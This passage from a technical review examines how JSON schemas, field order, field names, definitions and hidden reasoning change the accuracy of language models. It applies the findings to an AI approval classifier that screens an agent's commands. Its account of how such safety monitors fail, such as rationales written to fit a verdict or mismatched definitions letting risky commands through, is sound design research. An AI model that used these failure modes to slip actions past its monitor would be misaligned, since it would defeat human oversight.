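Detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by about eight points, and requiring JSON lowered it by another 28 points for one and 19 for the other. Sonnet's accuracy did not drop. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, and that stronger models have enough for both.

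The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks in the table. Sonnet scored 93% in a related run with the same long schema, but when Fan repeated that condition later, it scored 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model. But the drop occurred only with the long schema, so for anyone who uses that service, it is still an effect of the schema.

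Fan also varied the length of the schema. Haiku's accuracy was 90.3% with a single reasoning field and an answer, 86.0% with a list of steps, and 55.3% with the long schema. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the same three schemas was 58.3%, 47.1% and 36.3%. The longer schemas had more fields, deeper nesting and longer instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three-field object for the force-push is much closer to the short end of this range.

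A schema with only an answer field caused a different problem, because it left the model no room to work out the answer. GPT-4o scored 17% with it, compared with 56% in free text and 59% when the schema also had a reasoning field. A classifier that returns a single label has the same problem unless it can reason before its visible output begins, although many risk verdicts need far less reasoning than a hard mathematics problem.

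The largest loss in Fan's experiments came from a forced function call. GPT-4o mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the long schema, and 10% when it had to submit its answer by calling a function. Under the forced call, the model wrote only the function's arguments, with no text before them. When the function was optional, the model called it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. A developer who forces a call to a function like `submit_verdict` should therefore check that the model can still reason before giving its verdict.

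### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows no loss of accuracy in one of these studies and a 36-point loss in the other. The studies' different length limits explain most of this conflict.

Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. Haiku never reached this limit in free text, but with the long schema it reached the limit on 49% of the problems and got about nine in ten of those wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, 2% of the answers reached it and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. This narrowed the accuracy gap with free text from 36.2 points to 4.7.

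Schema length explains at least part of the remaining gap. With one reasoning field and an answer, which is nearly the schema that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored slightly higher than in free text in both studies. Even the remaining 4.7 points may not be due to JSON. At the larger limit, the long schema did better than the detailed prose prompt did at the smaller one. Isolating the effect of the format would require running the prose control at the larger limit too.

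Difficulty matters mainly because the model needs more space to reason through hard problems. On GSM8K's easy problems, Haiku scored 96% with and without the long schema. Lee and colleagues used competition problems of mixed difficulty, while Fan used only the hardest level. Haiku's free-text accuracy was still similar on both sets (about 92% and 89%).

Truncation doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy with the long schema only from 34% to 36%. For that model, the format or the schema's demands interfered with the reasoning.

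These two kinds of loss would affect an approval system differently. When a response broke off, Fan's scoring program took the last number in it as the answer, which was nearly always wrong. An approval system that expects the decision last and fails closed would instead refuse the action, so truncation would mostly block harmless commands. Poorer reasoning in a complete object could let a dangerous command through as easily as it could block a harmless one.

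### When enforcement does the damage

*Inference for Reasoning Models* found the opposite of what Lee and colleagues did, with enforcement taking 25 points from Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, since there is no Llama model among Lee and colleagues' six open-weight models. But several other experiments used Llama models of the same size on GSM8K, and they disagree widely:

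| | Model | Free reasoning | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tam and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 48.9% | – |
| Kurt | Llama 3 8B | – | – | 78% |
| *Constrained Decoding* | Llama 3 8B | 76.4% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

In *Constrained Decoding*, enforcing the format seems to have raised accuracy by 30 points, from 42.1% to about 72%. Nearly all of that gain came from fixing syntax. Without enforcement, only 58.7% of the answers parsed, and the study counted the rest as wrong. Accuracy among the answers that did parse was already about 72% (42.1 / 58.7), the same as with enforcement, which made almost all answers valid. The most extreme case was Gemma 2 9B, which went from 0% to 86.7% on the same task. Almost none of its answers parsed without enforcement. A common cause of such failures was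 a Markdown code fence around the JSON, which many real programs would strip.

This leaves the 25-point loss unexplained. It seems unlikely that the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 alone made the model so much more sensitive to a required format. The experiments also used different decoding software and prompts. The grammar could have caused the loss by leading the model to cut its reasoning short, and comparing the length of the answers with and without enforcement would show whether it did. Without that comparison, the figure is best read as a warning about one combination of model, schema and software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* itself advises developers to measure the loss of accuracy on the exact combination they plan to use.

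Small models seem more likely to lose accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied models small enough to run cheaply or on a user's own device. Fan reports that strictly enforcing the format in that study made every output valid but lowered accuracy by as much as 8.7 points.

### Gains from ruling out wrong answers

When *Constrained Decoding* kept the prompt and the expected format the same, enforcement maintained or improved accuracy across eleven open-weight models. The experiment distinguished two kinds of constraint. A format constraint required a JSON object but allowed any text as the answer. A validity constraint also ruled out answers that could not be right, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the puzzle had four names.

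When the outputs already parsed, most of the accuracy gain came from the validity constraint. Llama 3 8B, reasoning freely before writing a JSON answer to the letter puzzle, scored 53.6% with no enforcement, 53.6% with the format constraint and 71.0% with the validity constraint. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". The validity constraint required a fourth letter, so the model completed the answer as "oyaa". In other cases, the constraint removed stray spaces between the letters.

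Gains of this size are unlikely for a simple verdict. The number of letters narrows down the possible answers, but a rule that the decision must be "approve" or "deny" doesn't help the model choose between them. This fits the film-review test in the same study, where restricting the model to the two labels made almost no difference.

The closest equivalent for an approval model would be a schema that rules out contradictions. Suppose the schema forbids approval whenever `risk_level` is "critical". Once the model has written "critical", the mask removes "approve" and the system denies the request. This prevents one kind of dangerous error, but if the model mistakenly rates a harmless command "critical", it can't correct itself and the system blocks the command.

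### An experiment that found almost no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express (2025) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They gave the model eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They converted one prompt template between formats so that every version asked for the same reasoning and answer, and they repeated the tests with differently worded instructions.

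The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a task and a format, each tested at two thresholds of statistical significance, 5% and 10%. The five exceptions come from three pairs. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on the letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%. Both differences were significant at both thresholds. YAML also lowered accuracy on a programming task from 83.1% to 79.1%, but that difference was significant only at the 10% threshold. Yuan and colleagues therefore found two significant differences at the 5% threshold, where 24 tests would produce about one false alarm on average even if the format never made any difference.

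But a result that isn't significant doesn't prove the format had no effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, yet the scenario was counted as showing no effect. An eight-point change could matter a great deal in practice, but the test had too little data to distinguish it from chance.

Two of the eight tasks used German credit data, so they are closer to risk judgement than school mathematics is. On the fact-checking task, GPT-4o scored 69.3% in free text and 70.0% in JSON. On the financial inference task, it scored 48.4% in free text and 49.5% in JSON. The second task is weak evidence, because a model that is wrong about half the time has less accuracy to lose. Yuan and colleagues also found that small models were more sensitive to format than GPT-4o, while OpenAI's o3, which uses hidden reasoning, was consistently resilient.

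### From mathematics to risk

Most of the large accuracy losses occurred on problems that need a long chain of steps, where missing one step makes the answer wrong. Judging risk usually takes fewer steps. For the force-push, the judgement depends on whether other people use the branch, whether the programmer agreed to replace the shared copy, and whether anyone could recover the lost work. If these facts are plain in the agent's history, a short rationale field has room for all of them.

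Evidence suggests that format matters less for classification. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested constrained decoding on 11 models. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind usually used in products, often got worse at generating text under constraints but stayed stable on classification. Base models, which lack that training, often improved.

A comparison within a single model supports this. Besides mathematics, *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested whether models could choose the right function and arguments for a request. Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost 25 points on mathematics, was right 55.5% of the time with and without an enforced schema. It already wrote valid function calls, and the task needed little written working. But a valid format did not guarantee good judgement. Mistral-7B also wrote valid calls, but when none of the available functions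 suited the request, it called one anyway more than half the time. An approval model that handled risky requests this way would return valid objects but approve far too many requests.

The effect of a required format may depend on the type of reasoning involved, even when the task looks like classification. On multiple-choice questions, Fan's long schema raised Haiku's accuracy in law by 15 points and lowered it in physics by 13. Fan suggests that the schema helped with law because it made the model go through the options one at a time, whereas physics required a derivation. Each subject had only 100 questions and one run, so the figures are rough. Checking a command against a written policy seems closer to the law questions, while working out what a long script will delete seems closer to physics, or to the logic puzzles on which most of Lee and colleagues' open-weight models lost accuracy.

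So a format that doesn't reduce accuracy on typical requests may still reduce it on the few that require the model to trace consequences over many steps. If those few include the dangerous requests, which are rare, average accuracy will barely fall.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of December 2026. The most capable model in them was probably Claude Opus 4.7, which Fan gave 133 difficult competition problems. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It got ten problems right only in free text and three only in JSON, which is too few to rule out chance. Newer models may well lose less accuracy, since the newer commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested mostly handled JSON well. But an approval model may have to judge many requests quickly, which gives developers a reason to choose a small, cheap model, and the small models lost the most accuracy.

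### Reasoning first, formatting second

The most consistent remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to write structured output. There are three common ways to do this. The developer can make two calls, one to get a free-text answer and one to convert it to the required format. The model can reason in free text and then switch to JSON within one response. The model can also use hidden reasoning before it writes its response.

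Fan tested a prompt that told the model to think freely and then write the JSON. The share of the loss that this recovers is

recovery = (reasoning first − JSON throughout) / (free text − JSON throughout).

GPT-4o mini scored 59.6% in free text, 37.4% with JSON throughout and 56.7% when it reasoned first, so reasoning first recovered 19.3 of the 22.2 points lost, or 87%. Haiku recovered 80% of its loss. GPT-4o scored higher than it had in free text, perhaps because the two-part prompt was itself more helpful. GPT-4o mini's result is the most informative because truncation played no part in its loss. For Haiku, raising the length limit alone had recovered 87%, slightly more than reasoning first did.

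Lee and colleagues tested two separate calls on their open-weight models. Accuracy was on average 6.8 points higher than with reasoning inside the structure. It improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and fell significantly in two. Hidden reasoning gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but made 11 combinations significantly worse. With hidden reasoning, the difference between free text and structured output nearly disappeared on most of the reasoning tasks. In Fan's small test, hidden reasoning similarly narrowed Opus 4.7's loss from 5.3 points to 2.3.

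Two calls take longer and use roughly twice as many tokens, which matters when an agent has to wait for each approval. The single-response method that *Thinking Before Constraining* proposed added fewer than 15 tokens in the tests in *Constrained Decoding*. With the format enforced in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned before the JSON and 63.4% when it reasoned inside it. The benefit was much smaller for the larger and newer Qwen3.5-9B, which was already strong and scored 93.9% and 91.9% respectively. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which the model writes an unrestricted draft and then converts it under the format's rules.

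Converting a free-text answer into the required format can change the answer. Tam and colleagues found that converted answers were nearly always as accurate as the free-text ones, but Llama 3 8B sometimes introduced errors. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the converted answers were sometimes more accurate than the free text. Qwen3-8B scored seven points higher on the science questions after conversion, so the second call must have done more than reformat. It may have picked a final answer where the first response had not.

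That kind of help can raise scores on a mathematics benchmark, but in an approval system it could turn an undecided review into an approval. Suppose the free-text review of the force-push ends with "this is probably fine if the colleague has finished". The second call has to choose between "approve" and "deny", so it may drop the condition and approve. A developer can guard against this by requiring the free text to end with an explicit decision and refusing the action if that decision is missing or differs from the one in the object.

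## Do the order and wording of the fields change the verdict?

In the original force-push object, the model wrote a rationale that mentioned the colleagues before it wrote "deny". With the same fields in a different order, it might return this instead:

```json
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "risk_level": "low",
  "rationale": "The user asked for a tidier history, and a force-push is the usual way to publish one."
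}
```

Everything in this rationale is true, but the model wrote it only after "approve", as text that fits that decision.

### How reasons can change a verdict

When the rationale comes first, the probability of a denial is an average over all the rationales the model might write:

P(deny) = Σ p(r | request) × p(deny | request, r),

where the sum runs over every possible rationale r. Suppose 70% of the rationales mention the colleagues, and the model then denies the request with probability 0.9. The other 30% mention only the tidier history, and the model then denies it with probability 0.2. The total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. When the decision comes first, the model has to give a probability of "deny" straight away, and it might give 0.45.

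The two orders can give different answers because a language model's probabilities need not be consistent across them. If they were, p(r) × p(deny | r) would equal p(deny) × p(r | deny), and the order would not matter. But the two orders are different texts, and the model may be much better at recognising a reason to deny once it has written it down than at anticipating it.

Writing the reasons first can also make a verdict worse. If the model leaves the colleagues out of its rationale, the chance of a denial is 0.2, compared with 0.45 with no rationale. A model that tends to write bad rationales may therefore judge better without them.

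Putting the decision first has practical advantages. A program that reads the output as it arrives can act before the model finishes its explanation, and output that is cut off halfway will still contain a decision. A rationale written after the decision can also reveal a mistake. If the model approves the force-push and then writes that the user never agreed to replace the shared copy, a program or person checking for contradictions can stop the command, but only if they wait for the rationale.

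### Experiments that swapped the order

An early experiment found that order had a large effect on scores. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The models answered in JSON, with a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, though its reasons were similar in both cases. A system that blocked everything above 4 would block a set with the average score only when the reasons came first.

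Chen and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the change may or may not have made them more accurate. All 25 sets contained at least one problem, such as a repetition or a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether putting reasons first would also have made the model harsher on faultless dialogues. A similar shift might lead an approval model to block more dangerous commands, more harmless ones, or both.

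The effect also depended on the model and the prompt. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. When it gave only a score, the average was 6.74, so asking for reasons after the score seems to have raised the average by almost a point. With a differently worded format instruction, the same request lowered the average from 8.18 to 7.55. The request can affect the score because it is in the prompt, even though the model writes the reasons afterwards.

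The prompts also contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the gaps between the formats shrank. Writing reasons first may have helped the models apply the rules. Approval models usually work from a detailed policy, so they might show the larger effect, but the experiment did not test this.

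A more recent comparison used human labels and found no advantage for reasons first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, worked with 700 real conversations between users and a chatbot from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Experts had scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. Three Qwen models then scored the same conversations in plain text, with a one-sentence rationale before the score, after it, or not at all. The results below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when the model and the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict:

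| | Reason first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

For the two Qwen3 models, changing the order changed the results by 0.01 and 0.04. Each model's best result varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between subsets of the data, so these differences are negligible. The drop for Qwen2.5-14B is far too large to dismiss as variation between subsets. Sun and colleagues suspect that less capable models invent justifications and then score to match them. A bad rationale could harm the force-push verdict in the same way.

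Qwen2.5-14B's Pearson correlation with the experts fell only from 0.577 to 0.476 when the reason came first. Scores that are too high or too low overall reduce Krippendorff's alpha but not correlation. Much of the lost agreement therefore probably came from scores shifting or being squeezed into a narrower range, and less of it from the model becoming worse at telling good conversations from bad ones. A developer could partly correct a shift by moving the threshold, if someone had labelled enough cases to detect it.

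Qwen3-Max did best when it wrote the score first, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the benefit of explicit reasoning. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because the model wrote its reasoning after the score. If the difference is real, a likelier cause is the prompt, which instructed the model to work out a rationale and then a score, regardless of which it wrote first.

The same experiment shows that a judge can become tied to one order. M-Prometheus, a specialised judge built on Qwen2.5-14B, was trained to write its feedback before its score. It reached 0.49, which is better than the original model did when it gave reasons first but worse than when it gave only a score.

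Satisfaction is an overall impression, and a one-sentence rationale leaves little room for reasoning. Judging the force-push depends on a few specific facts, so a rationale that mentions them is more likely to help. The Alibaba results are still good evidence against assuming that putting reasons first is always safer.

### The order that providers use

For a time, Google's Gemini service sorted schema fields alphabetically, so a developer who put the rationale first could still get the verdict first. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, Castillo (2024) describes a December test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash was given a schema with a `reasoning` field followed by an `answer` field. The model wrote its answer before its reasoning, and accuracy fell by more than ten points on each of three reasoning tasks. Castillo then tried 100 randomly generated schemas, and the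 fields in every output came back in alphabetical order.

Castillo renamed `answer` to `solution`, which comes after `reasoning` in the alphabet. The drop disappeared except on the object-tracking task, where a gap remained. Because renaming the field changed little else, this is good evidence that order matters when a problem needs several steps. On the letter puzzle, Tam and colleagues had recorded 0.7% with the same Gemini feature and 65% in free text. Castillo recorded 81% with the feature and 83% in free text, although these figures also reflect better prompts.

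A developer classifying presentation slides described the same problem in *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The model filled in `primary_categories` before `reasoning`, which the developer noticed only because the program displayed the output as it arrived. Another developer suggested adding prefixes, as in `a_reasoning` and `b_primary_categories`, so that alphabetical order would put the reasoning first. Without prefixes, alphabetical order would have arranged the force-push schema's fields as `decision`, `rationale`, `risk_level`.

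Another forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes Google's documentation at the time, which described this alphabetical ordering of properties as the service's default. In November 2025, Google announced that the service now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

Google illustrated the change with a content moderation schema that puts the reason before the type of spam but after the choice between spam and not spam. The model returns one of two objects. The object for spam starts with a `reason` field and then gives the type of spam, and the object for other content starts with a `summary` field. The model therefore chooses between spam and not spam when it writes the name of the first field. The reason can still influence whether it says "phishing" or "scam". A schema with one object for approval and another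 for denial would also make the model decide before giving reasons, even without a `decision` field at the top. A single object with the rationale first avoids this.

OpenAI's structured output produces fields in schema order and requires every field to be present. But if the rationale can be null, the model can still give its decision without giving reasons first.

Anthropic also keeps the order of the schema, except that required fields come before optional ones. Suppose a developer lists `rationale`, `risk_level` and `decision` in that order but marks only the last two as required, because the program needs only those to act. The output will then be `risk_level`, `decision`, `rationale`. Making `rationale` optional has changed a reason-first classifier into a decision-first one, though it seems only to relax a requirement. Anthropic advises developers who care about order to mark every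 field as required.

These rules have changed before and could change again. Many programs convert the output into an object and discard the original text, so a developer who wants to check the order should look at the raw output.

### The name of a field

In JSON, a field's name comes just before its value, so it is part of the text that the model continues. A field called `reasons_to_deny` might lead to different content from one called `rationale`, even if the program reading the output treats them identically.

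Le tested the effect of a name on seven small open-weight models, using GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems called Math500. The schema had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. In the neutral version, the reasoning field was called `steps`. In the other version, its name was a whole instruction, to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. Le changed the name in the prompt, in the decoder, or in both. These are the GSM8K results for three of the models:

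| | Neutral name | New name in prompt only | New name in decoder only | New name in both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 63.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 77.0% | 69.8% | 76.7% |

Changing only the field name that the decoder enforced raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12. In this unusual setup, the prompt still described a field called `steps` while the decoder forced the model to write a different name. When the prompt and the decoder both used the new name, Llama-3.2-3B scored eight points higher than with the neutral name. Six of the seven models improved in that condition, and the seventh lost two points. Llama-3.2-3B's large loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch rather than the wording.

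A mismatch like that can happen in practice when a developer renames a field in the code that builds the schema but forgets to update the example object in the prompt. Commercial services that add their own description of the schema to the prompt will use the new name, but the prompt will still contain the developer's old example.

The results are less stable than they appear in the table. Le produced them by always taking the most probable token. With random sampling, the effects for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed about the same, but for the DeepSeek model, changing only the enforced name produced a loss of 13.4 points instead of a gain of 6.4. On Math500, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

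Le's new field name was an instruction to think harder, which helps with mathematics. In a risk classifier, a name can also favour one verdict. The name `reasons_to_deny` implies that such reasons exist, so a model that has to fill in the field will probably find some, whereas `justification` may lead the model to defend the action. OpenAI recommends clear and intuitive names, and for a risk classifier it would be sensible to make them neutral between the verdicts too.

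Le's instruction would also be a poor field name for Claude models, because it could trigger the refusals that Anthropic warns about. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* makes an exception for these refusals, advising developers to change the prompt instead of retrying on another model.

### Definitions in the schema

A schema can also describe each field in ordinary language. Some developers use these descriptions to define their categories, and others put the definitions in the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions to the model. For the force-push, the definition of "critical" could go in either place.

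In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested whether the location matters. Models classified 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. Twelve messages stated a conclusion and then a reason, such as "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." Another twelve gave the reason first, twelve gave no reason, and twelve left the conclusion unstated. Lin named the four categories with nonsense words (tomil, varek, selmo and drava) so that the models would have to use the definitions. Without any definitions, most models scored close to the 25% that guessing would produce. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, but Lin found that it was using only two of the labels and that these happened to suit the test.

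Lin ran each condition five times on ten configurations: six models with hidden reasoning off, and four of those models again with it set to medium. In one condition, the system prompt defined the labels correctly, but the schema attached the same definitions to the wrong labels. In another, the schema contained the definitions and required a reasoning field before the label. Lin tested that field only on configurations that had room to improve.

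| | Hidden reasoning | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Right in prompt, wrong in schema | In schema, plus reasoning field |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0% | 91.3% | 93.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 100% | 100% | 75.8% | – |
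| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8% | 52.5% | 7.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9% | 83.8% | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 97.9% | 98.8% | 94.2% | – |

When the definitions were consistent, their location made a difference of more than two points in only two configurations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, both without hidden reasoning, did 11 to 13 points better with the definitions in the system prompt than in the schema. Formatting may explain this as much as location does. When Lin kept the definitions in GPT-5.4's system prompt but wrote them as a block of JSON, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, slightly below the schema result. With the definitions in the user's message, accuracy was 68.3%, also below the schema result.

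The conflicting definitions had much larger effects. Haiku's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, so a result this far below chance means that Haiku was mostly following the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the definitions in the two places conflicted. This is more worrying for a developer because GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the definitions in either place, so no ordinary test would have revealed a problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which made less use of definitions in the schema, were barely affected.

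An approval system could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a company adds to its system prompt that overwriting a shared branch is always "critical", but the schema still describes "critical" as permanent loss of customer data. Some models would follow the old description and rate the force-push "high", which might let it through. Lin notes that swapping all the definitions is the most extreme disagreement possible and that outdated or incomplete descriptions could have weaker effects. Either way, a developer can easily prevent the mismatch by keeping a single copy of the definitions and having the software insert it wherever the model needs it.

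Software can also add text to a field's description that the developer didn't write. Anthropic's service does not enforce minimum and maximum values for numbers, so its libraries usually remove these limits from the schema and mention them in the field's description. If a schema has a risk score from 0 to 100, the range then serves only as guidance, and the decoder will not stop the model from writing 150. Some of the libraries check the answer against the original limits afterwards.

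### What 48 messages can show

The reasoning field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations where Lin tested it. Each configuration was also more accurate with the field than with the definitions in the system prompt. This may be the experiment's most useful finding for developers, because adding a field is easy.

With only 48 messages, each one is worth 2.1 points, so GPT-4.1's loss of 12.5 points from having its definitions in the schema amounts to six messages. Lin's five runs show that the models answer these messages in much the same way each time, but not how they would do on new ones. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the location effects of 11 to 13 points could be due to the choice of messages. Comparing the conditions message by message would be more precise. The larger effects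 are less likely to be due to that choice. Haiku's loss of 45 points is more than five times its standard error, and each gain from the reasoning field is at least about two and a half times its own.

The reasoning field helped with Lin's messages, while a rationale before the score didn't help in the Alibaba experiment, probably because the tasks differ. To classify one of Lin's messages, a model has to find the conclusion, find the reason, see which comes first and look up the matching nonsense word, so writing down the steps is useful. Rating a user's satisfaction has no such steps. Alibaba's models also had only one sentence for their rationale.

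Risk judgements include both kinds. Checking whether a written policy covers the force-push is like Lin's task, while deciding whether an agent's behaviour looks suspicious is more like judging satisfaction. A reasoning field is therefore more likely to help with policies that have explicit conditions. Lin also found that many ordinary classification tasks were too easy to show any effect, because the models could already infer the categories. The effects in the table are therefore most likely to appear when a policy departs from what a model would assume. In Lin's tests with several fields, location had no reliable effect in either direction.

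### When a label's name and its definition disagree

If the labels are nonsense words, a model has only their definitions to use. Real risk labels such as "critical" and "unsafe" have everyday meanings, which a model may follow instead of the policy.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow a label's definition or its name. They used three collections of political texts that people had already labelled: news reports about protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They moved each definition to a different label, in ten different arrangements, so that the definition of a rally, for example, might appear under "march". A model that followed the new definitions would switch labels. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, followed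 the new definition 10.8% of the time and kept the original label 55.8% of the time. Most of its remaining answers matched neither.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better. In a smaller test with one arrangement, it followed the new definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports and kept the original label for 57%. It never followed a new definition on the manifesto sentences, which had 49 labels.

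Even when names and definitions agreed, the definitions often added little. Mishra and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) with recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the protest reports, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.66 with the label names alone and 0.65 with the full definitions. Definitions helped more on the reports of violence, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.70.

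Swapping definitions is an artificial test, and a model that fails it might still follow a policy that only narrows a word's meaning. The models tested are also older open-weight ones, and Lin's results show that newer models can apply unfamiliar definitions perfectly when no familiar name competes with them. But the same difficulty applies to risk labels. If a policy reserves "critical" for actions that nobody can undo, a model may still use it for anything alarming, such as a force-push that a colleague could reverse from a backup. In Codex, this mistake would block the command regardless of what the user had authorised.

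A developer could use codes such as R1 to R4, which have no everyday meaning, but the model would then depend entirely on the definitions. Lin's models did, and some of them applied the definitions badly. Descriptive names that match the policy closely, such as "irreversible" instead of "critical", may be a better choice.

Examples had more influence than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a full set of reassigned definitions and similar texts that still had their original labels, and its F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match the definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Further training on the original labels made two small models keep those labels more often on all three collections, and only one of the six model-collection combinations showed a reliable gain in following new definitions.

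This matters when a company changes its policy. If the approval model's prompt includes past verdicts as examples, or the company trained the model on them, rewriting the definitions may have little effect unless the company also relabels the old examples.

### Does order matter when the reasoning is hidden?

A model that uses hidden reasoning can weigh the colleagues' work before it starts writing the JSON object, so it may have considered the request fully even when the decision field comes first. If so, the order of the visible fields should matter much less.

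Lin's results for GPT-5.4 support this. Turning on hidden reasoning raised its accuracy from 80% to 100%, as much as adding a reasoning field did. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that hidden reasoning nearly eliminated the drop in performance caused by a required format on most reasoning tasks.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are evidence on the other side. It scored 82.9% with hidden reasoning off and 81.7% with it on, and adding a reasoning field raised the second figure to 99.2%. Lin concludes that the benefit comes from how the schema organises the information and not only from extra reasoning. A simpler possibility is that Sonnet often skipped hidden reasoning even when it was on. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its version of hidden reasoning, the model may skip this step for simple requests under the adaptive setting. Lin's messages are short, so many may have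 counted as simple, whereas a required field would have made Sonnet write out its reasoning every time. Counting the responses that contained hidden reasoning would help to decide between these explanations.

None of these results tests field order directly, because Lin compared a reasoning field before the label with no reasoning field. A direct test would enable hidden reasoning and compare verdicts when the reasoning field comes before the label and when it comes after.

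The answer also depends on whether the model does any hidden reasoning. Developers can't turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. They can on Claude Haiku 5.5, except at its highest effort settings, and a fast, cheap model like Haiku is a natural choice for approving a stream of small commands. Some models also accept a forced function call, and Anthropic notes that the response then begins with the call and contains no hidden reasoning. An approval model that returns its verdict this way may be able to reason only in the schema's fields, and their order would then matter as much as it does for an older model.

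When hidden reasoning does take place, the model may settle on "deny" there and then write the `rationale` field to fit, even if that field comes before the decision in the object. Putting the rationale first lets the written reasons influence the decision, but an auditor can't assume that they did. The rationale may also be the only explanation the auditor sees, because Anthropic never returns the original reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on its newer models, no text at all.

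## Does splitting a risk judgement into a rubric improve it?

Until now, the approval model has judged the force-push as a whole. A developer could instead ask it four narrower questions and let a program turn the answers into a decision. Is the action reversible? Did the user authorise it? Does it affect only the user? Does it keep secrets private? For the force-push, the model might return this:

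```json
{
  "reversible": false,
  "authorised": false,
  "affects_only_user": false,
  "keeps_secrets_private": true
}
```

In every field, `true` is the reassuring answer, so the program can count each `false` as a failure. This is rubric decomposition, which replaces one overall judgement with several criteria and a rule for combining them. The developer writes that rule, so the model no longer makes the whole decision. An auditor can then see which criterion stopped the command.

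The four questions above form a yes/no checklist. With scored criteria, the model would instead rate each item on a scale, such as reversibility from 1 to 5. An overall score combines everything into a single number. Yes/no answers are the easiest to check against the facts, but they don't record degree. For example, the force-push is partly reversible if the colleague still has a copy of the lost work on a laptop, so neither `true` nor `false` describes it well.

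Models can also favour a score because of its position in the list of options. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a five-point scale and varied the order of the scores. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked whichever score came last 31% of the time, while an unbiased model would do so 20% of the time. For five of the six models, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine.

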